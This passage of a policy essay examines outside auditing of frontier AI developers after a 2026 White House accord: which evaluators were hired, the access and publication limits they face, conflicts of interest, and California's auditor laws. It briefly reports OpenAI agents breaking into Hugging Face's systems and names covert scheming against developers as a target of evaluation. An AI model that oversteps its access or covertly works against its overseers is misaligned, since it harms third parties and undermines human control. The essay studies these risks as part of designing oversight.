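| The ministry's team later called that hazard tolerable | Only if the re-review took place after that decision or covered later changes. |
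| The paperwork did not match the aircraft | Not from the file alone. The re-reviewer would have to inspect aircraft and talk to the crews. |
| Everyone assumed that the aircraft was safe | Not if the re-reviewer made the same assumption. |

A random sample of four from a list of 100 hazards, for example, would include the duct only 4 percent of the time. But finding any open hazard could have stopped the sign-off. It should have led the re-reviewer to search for others, as Dallas advises, and that search would have shown that the safety case was unfinished.

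A re-review that checked only procedure might have done no good. It could have confirmed that BAE Systems had delivered its reports, the parties had met and an independent adviser had signed. The re-reviewer would have needed to read the full analysis of at least a few hazards and check what evidence supported each conclusion.

The timing of a re-review would have mattered just as much. Two years passed between the handover meetings and the crash, so a re-review soon after the sign-off would have left time to investigate the duct. The re-reviewer would also have needed the power to reopen the safety case, because the ministry's team had already accepted it and had good reason not to look at it again.

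## Who will audit AI developers, who pays them, and who would check them

The leaders of six large AI companies have promised that their companies will have outside auditors by the end of 2026. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement they signed with President Trump on September 29. Each company picks its own auditor, and the Accord doesn't assign anyone to check the auditors' work.

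### What the companies promised

The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of checks. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works, and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess it. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

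The Accord set no dates. The companies agreed some on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
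| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline just by signing a contract. It could also hire the auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check.

The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. The government does not select or approve the auditors.

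The audits could also be narrow. An auditor who only has to assess whether a company's controls work as intended might confirm that a monitoring system runs as designed, without asking whether the design would catch a dangerous model. Someone reviewing a safety document would have to ask that.

### The auditors named so far

In September, before the Accord, Anthropic became the first developer to choose an evaluator when it named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to test its models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

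OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The details in the table come mostly from the commentator Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
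| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

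OpenAI says this work supports its commitments under the Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named their auditors yet.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", but the agreements give them much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

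In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism.

Transluce's project is the closest to a re-review. OpenAI's staff have already designed and run the alignment tests, and Transluce will look for what they missed, with access to the results and safety case documents. If OpenAI saved a dated list of the weaknesses its own staff had found, Transluce could work without seeing it and then compare its findings with the list. The comparison would give a detection rate for OpenAI's internal review, although six weeks is short and the rate would cover only one kind of test.

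Zvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes this kind of check, in versions ranging from minimalist to comprehensive, so a company could start with a fairly cheap one.

### Audit firms ask for rules

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity." She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the quality of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit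 firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. Its summary acknowledges the commercial benefit of rules, which would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Schellman and A-LIGN have a point about undercutting. In Gujarat, plants paid less for an audit than a proper one cost, and auditors made up readings. But the rules that would help the two firms most wouldn't necessarily improve audits most. If a regulator required general accreditation in cybersecurity or quality management, established firms would qualify easily, while a small nonprofit that is better at testing models might not. A regulator could avoid favouring either by having candidates review a safety document with known faults and accrediting those who find enough of the faults.

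Desai also welcomes a new service from the AI Underwriting Company and AICPA, the accountants' professional body. It combines SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants check a company's controls over data and systems, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests don't check the auditor, but AICPA classes SOC 2 examinations as must-select work, so its existing programme could select one for an expert to re-read. The expert would probably know much more about documentation than about AI.

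### What the law requires

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers and requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and disclose how much, if at all, they used outside evaluators.

Two more laws followed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes how they work. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor that the state approves. Registered auditors:

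- may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity
- may not evaluate their own earlier work
- may not assign someone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months
- must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The last rule would make re-reviews much easier, because a re-reviewer could compare the first auditor's notes with the published report years later. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register. But as Mondaq describes them, neither law has the state re-review a sample of audits. The state would be more likely to learn of an auditor who broke the independence rules than of one who followed every rule and missed the main fault.

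SB 813 also gives companies a reason to want a favourable audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI model, a court may consider that the company was audited, though this doesn't settle the case. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore be safest with an auditor that is reputable but lenient.

California requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits under another 2026 law, SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). There are probably far more chatbot operators than frontier developers, so the state could try re-reviews on chatbot audits first. Governor Newsom has asked for advice on whether state-approved auditors should verify frontier companies' risk assessments.

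New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, with a new state office to oversee large developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing signatories with the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches early and can't find anyone suitable. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts. The office could use this power to repeat an outside evaluator's tests, but the code doesn't make that routine.

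Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills, none of which is law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the bills includes re-reviewing a sample of private audits among its main provisions, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But a regulator whose approval every model needed would already have to read the developer's evidence, so with little extra work it could write down its own objections before opening the outside auditor's report and then compare the two.

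### A body that would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for studies of how good AI audits are, and to publish the results.

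The paper recommends that audits of frontier developers start at the lowest of its four assurance levels, which corresponds to the best current practice. The companies closest to the cutting edge would soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation.

The most direct way to study audit quality would be to have a second auditor with the same access repeat part of the work without seeing the first auditor's results. The Accord's audits might suit this better than safety cases, because an auditor could mark each control on a fixed list as working or not. Two auditors using the same list can publish how often they agree, along with Cohen's kappa.

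Suppose a second auditor repeats the checks on 10 randomly chosen controls at each of the six companies and finds no errors. If the 60 checks were independent, this would rule out an error rate above about 5 percent. But errors within one audit tend to be correlated. With the same modest correlation as before (*ρ* = 0.2), the 60 checks carry about as much information as 21 independent ones and would rule out only error rates above about 13 percent. That is still far more informative than counting whole audits, because at one audit per company per year it would take almost ten years to collect the 59 clean results needed to rule out a rate above 5 percent.

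Repeating part of an audit would cost much less than repeating all of it. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lightest audit, redoing a fifth of the work would cost about $60,000 to $120,000, plus the time a second auditor needs to learn the company's systems.

Getting access for the second auditor is harder. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The first auditor's contract would need a clause that lets a second auditor use the same systems and read the first auditor's notes. Companies could add this clause now, before they hire auditors under the Accord, because it would be much harder to negotiate after a dispute.

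Some evaluators have begun to write their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR and Transluce. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If developers signed up to it, an evaluator could turn down bad terms without losing the work to a less demanding rival. But AEF-1 covers how an evaluation should be set up, so meeting the standard doesn't show whether the evaluator found the faults.

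Evaluators from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI has engaged, also helped to write the proposal for an auditor of auditors. They know the work well and are proposing scrutiny of themselves. But they would also gain from a larger market for audits, so someone from outside the field should have a say in how strict the new body is.

### Small evaluators need the clients, and large firms have other business with them

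Other professions typically require that each client provide less than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's income, but a specialist in frontier AI can hardly meet that limit. If an evaluator's income came equally from the six companies that signed the Accord, each would provide about 17 percent. The evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equally to bring each below 15 percent.

Developers' efforts to protect their secrets may further weaken evaluators' independence. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report. A small evaluator that sold only embedded evaluations would then depend on a single client. It would also be harder to compare how strictly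 the same team treats different developers. If evaluators instead kept a separate team for each developer, they could protect secrets with less harm to their independence.

A large firm doesn't have this problem. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, the $200 million a year would be roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the contract could matter a lot to Faculty and the people who run it, so any limit should apply to the unit that does the audit as well as to its parent company.

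Large firms also tend to have other business with developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, probably fails that standard. Accenture could lose more than the audit fee in a quarrel with Anthropic, though this doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

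A central fund like the one in Gujarat would stop a developer from using the audit fee as leverage, but it would not address the joint business group. To resolve that conflict, Accenture would have to give up either auditing or consulting, and the best-resourced firms might choose to keep consulting because losing it would be too expensive. Donations, which pay for METR's work, avoid both problems, but there may not be enough of them to cover six companies every year.

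### Access that a developer can withdraw

Even an evaluator with independent funding needs the developer to give it access. In summer 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI gave the investigators feedback and removed confidential information. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

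This is unusually good evidence of how depending on a developer for access affects a review. METR didn't need OpenAI's money, and the investigators were open about the problem, but the pressure still changed what they wrote.

Evaluators' rights to publish their findings have improved unevenly. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the company's gpt-oss tests. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before now decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full reports.

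Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new firm may not know what is secret. But a new firm also has the least reputation to rely on if it disputes a redaction, and the most to gain from a second contract. A neutral third party could decide these disputes instead.

Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A re-reviewer could then see where the first reviewer lacked access, and wouldn't mistake that for carelessness.

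This only works if employees are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva, two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. Developers have also discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work, which would make private conversations even harder.

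OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. The assessor should first save a dated copy of the original findings so that a re-reviewer can tell faults the assessor missed from faults OpenAI fixed.

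Evaluators depend on AI developers for access, and the best remedy is a legal right to it. Without that right, developers could put the terms of access in writing in advance, apply the same terms to every evaluator, and announce when they end an arrangement early and why. Developers could still be slow or unhelpful, but it would be harder for them to punish an evaluator quietly.

### Shares, job offers and the shortage of reviewers

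Many people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have worked for a developer and still own its shares. Requiring them to sell those shares before auditing may in practice exclude them for years, because Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies whose shareholders can't sell whenever they like. Shares in a rival are a problem too, because an auditor who owns them might profit from a harsh finding.

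People also move between AI developers and auditors in both directions. California's 12-month rule covers someone who leaves a developer and then audits it, but not an auditor who hopes to join the developer next, which is the greater danger if the developer pays several times more. KPMG got advance notice of its inspections partly by hiring people from the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on them.

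Owners of evaluation companies can face a larger version of the same temptation. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but another evaluator's owners might hope for such an offer and avoid upsetting the likely buyer. A contract could bar the developer from buying its assessor for, say, two years after the audit.

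The main objection to strict rules is that they would leave too few qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The shortage is real, although the Forum's members have an interest in loose rules.

The number of eligible reviewers can depend heavily on how conflict-of-interest rules are written. Suppose there are 100 qualified reviewers, of whom 40 own shares in a developer, 30 have worked for one in the past year, and 20 belong to an organisation that does other business with one. If these ties are independent, a strict rule that disqualifies anyone with a tie to any developer would leave only about 34 reviewers (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). A rule that disqualifies reviewers only from auditing developers they have ties to would leave about 83 for any one audit (0.92 × 0.94 × 0.96), assuming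 each tie is to just one of five developers and the ties are spread evenly. In reality the ties overlap, because former employees often own shares, so the strict rule would probably leave more than 34.

The strict rule could apply to the people who lead an audit and decide what counts as a serious fault, while the narrower rule could apply to specialists who check particular points. Someone with shares in the audited company could still explain how a training method works, as long as the report names them and discloses their interest. An audit needs only a few leaders, so 34 people might be enough for those roles.

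Strict rules against ties to developers suit re-reviews better than first reviews, because re-reviews need fewer people. Re-reviews could also show whether the looser rules for first reviewers do harm. If specialists with ties to a developer miss no more faults than those without, there is little reason to exclude them from first reviews.

### Do evaluators want AI to slow down?

Trump administration officials distrusted outside evaluators because of their ideological leanings, a concern that had little to do with money (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Eastland writes that its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear it could lead to human extinction.

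David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

These two suspected biases would lead to different mistakes. A reviewer who wants AI to slow down would raise too many objections about every developer. One who favours Anthropic would be lenient with it and harsher with its rivals. Re-reviewers could look for both patterns, but only if they count false alarms as well as missed faults, which Medicare's disparity rate did not.

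The published evidence doesn't fit the first suspicion very well. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks from several of its models were very low, while criticising the company's arguments. There is little published evidence on the second suspicion, because METR hasn't published comparable reviews of the same kind of report from Anthropic's rivals.

Mixing re-reviewers with different views on AI risk would be better than excluding people for their beliefs. If a re-reviewer who thinks the danger is exaggerated confirms an objection from one who fears AI will cause extinction, it is hard to blame the objection on ideology. Someone who worries about AI may also be more motivated to find faults, and officials could use an ideological test to remove reviewers whose findings they disliked.

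### Should a regulator do the re-reviews?

A regulator would find it easier to get access than a third party would. The law could let it demand the original documents, the first auditor's notes and the model itself, and it wouldn't need the developer to invite it back. A third party can get the same material only if the developer agrees. Developers could withhold the audits that went worst, so a private programme would struggle to show that its sample was random.

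Third parties have the advantage in skill, at least for now. METR, Apollo Research and others have several years of experience testing frontier models, and a new regulator would have to compete with developers' salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire capable people, although it is not a regulator. Outside evaluators are also short of staff. Mother Jones reported that investigators in the Hugging Face case had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

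On secrecy, the choice between a regulator and a third party is less clear. Every extra reader adds risk, and a regulator's staff can leak or change jobs like anyone else. A developer may also fear that the government will use what it reads against the developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, so OpenAI would have good reason to hesitate before giving auditors' notes to another part of the state government. A third party bound by a confidentiality agreement might get franker answers. The law could give a regulator some of the same advantage by restricting the use of re-review files in lawsuits, but that would disadvantage people suing over harm the AI had caused.

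Either kind of re-reviewer could lose its independence. A third party might become reluctant to upset the developers who gave it access. A regulator might become too friendly with the industry, or come under pressure from politicians who want the country's AI companies to look safe. The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board, which shows how quickly the leadership of a formally independent body can change. The president and the companies produced the Accord together, so a regulator under the same administration might not want to find that the Accord's audits were bad.

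A regulator and outside specialists could divide the work. The regulator would draw the sample, compel everyone to hand over the documents, and publish the results. The specialists would do the reading and testing, paid from a compulsory industry fee. They would have a guaranteed right to publish their own account if the regulator changed their findings. The developer couldn't choose the specialists or withhold the files, and the regulator couldn't easily suppress a result. The weak point is that auditors and re-reviewers come from the same small pool of experts, so some of those re-reviewing OpenAI's auditor this year might want to be OpenAI's auditor next year. A waiting period would help, and so would borrowing safety engineers from nuclear power and aviation, who rarely depend on AI developers for their next job.

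The United States has no regulator with these powers over frontier AI, so any re-review before Congress acts would have to be voluntary. The six companies could start with the contracts they are signing now. Each contract could let a second auditor in, require the first auditor to keep its notes, and have someone outside the company choose what to recheck.
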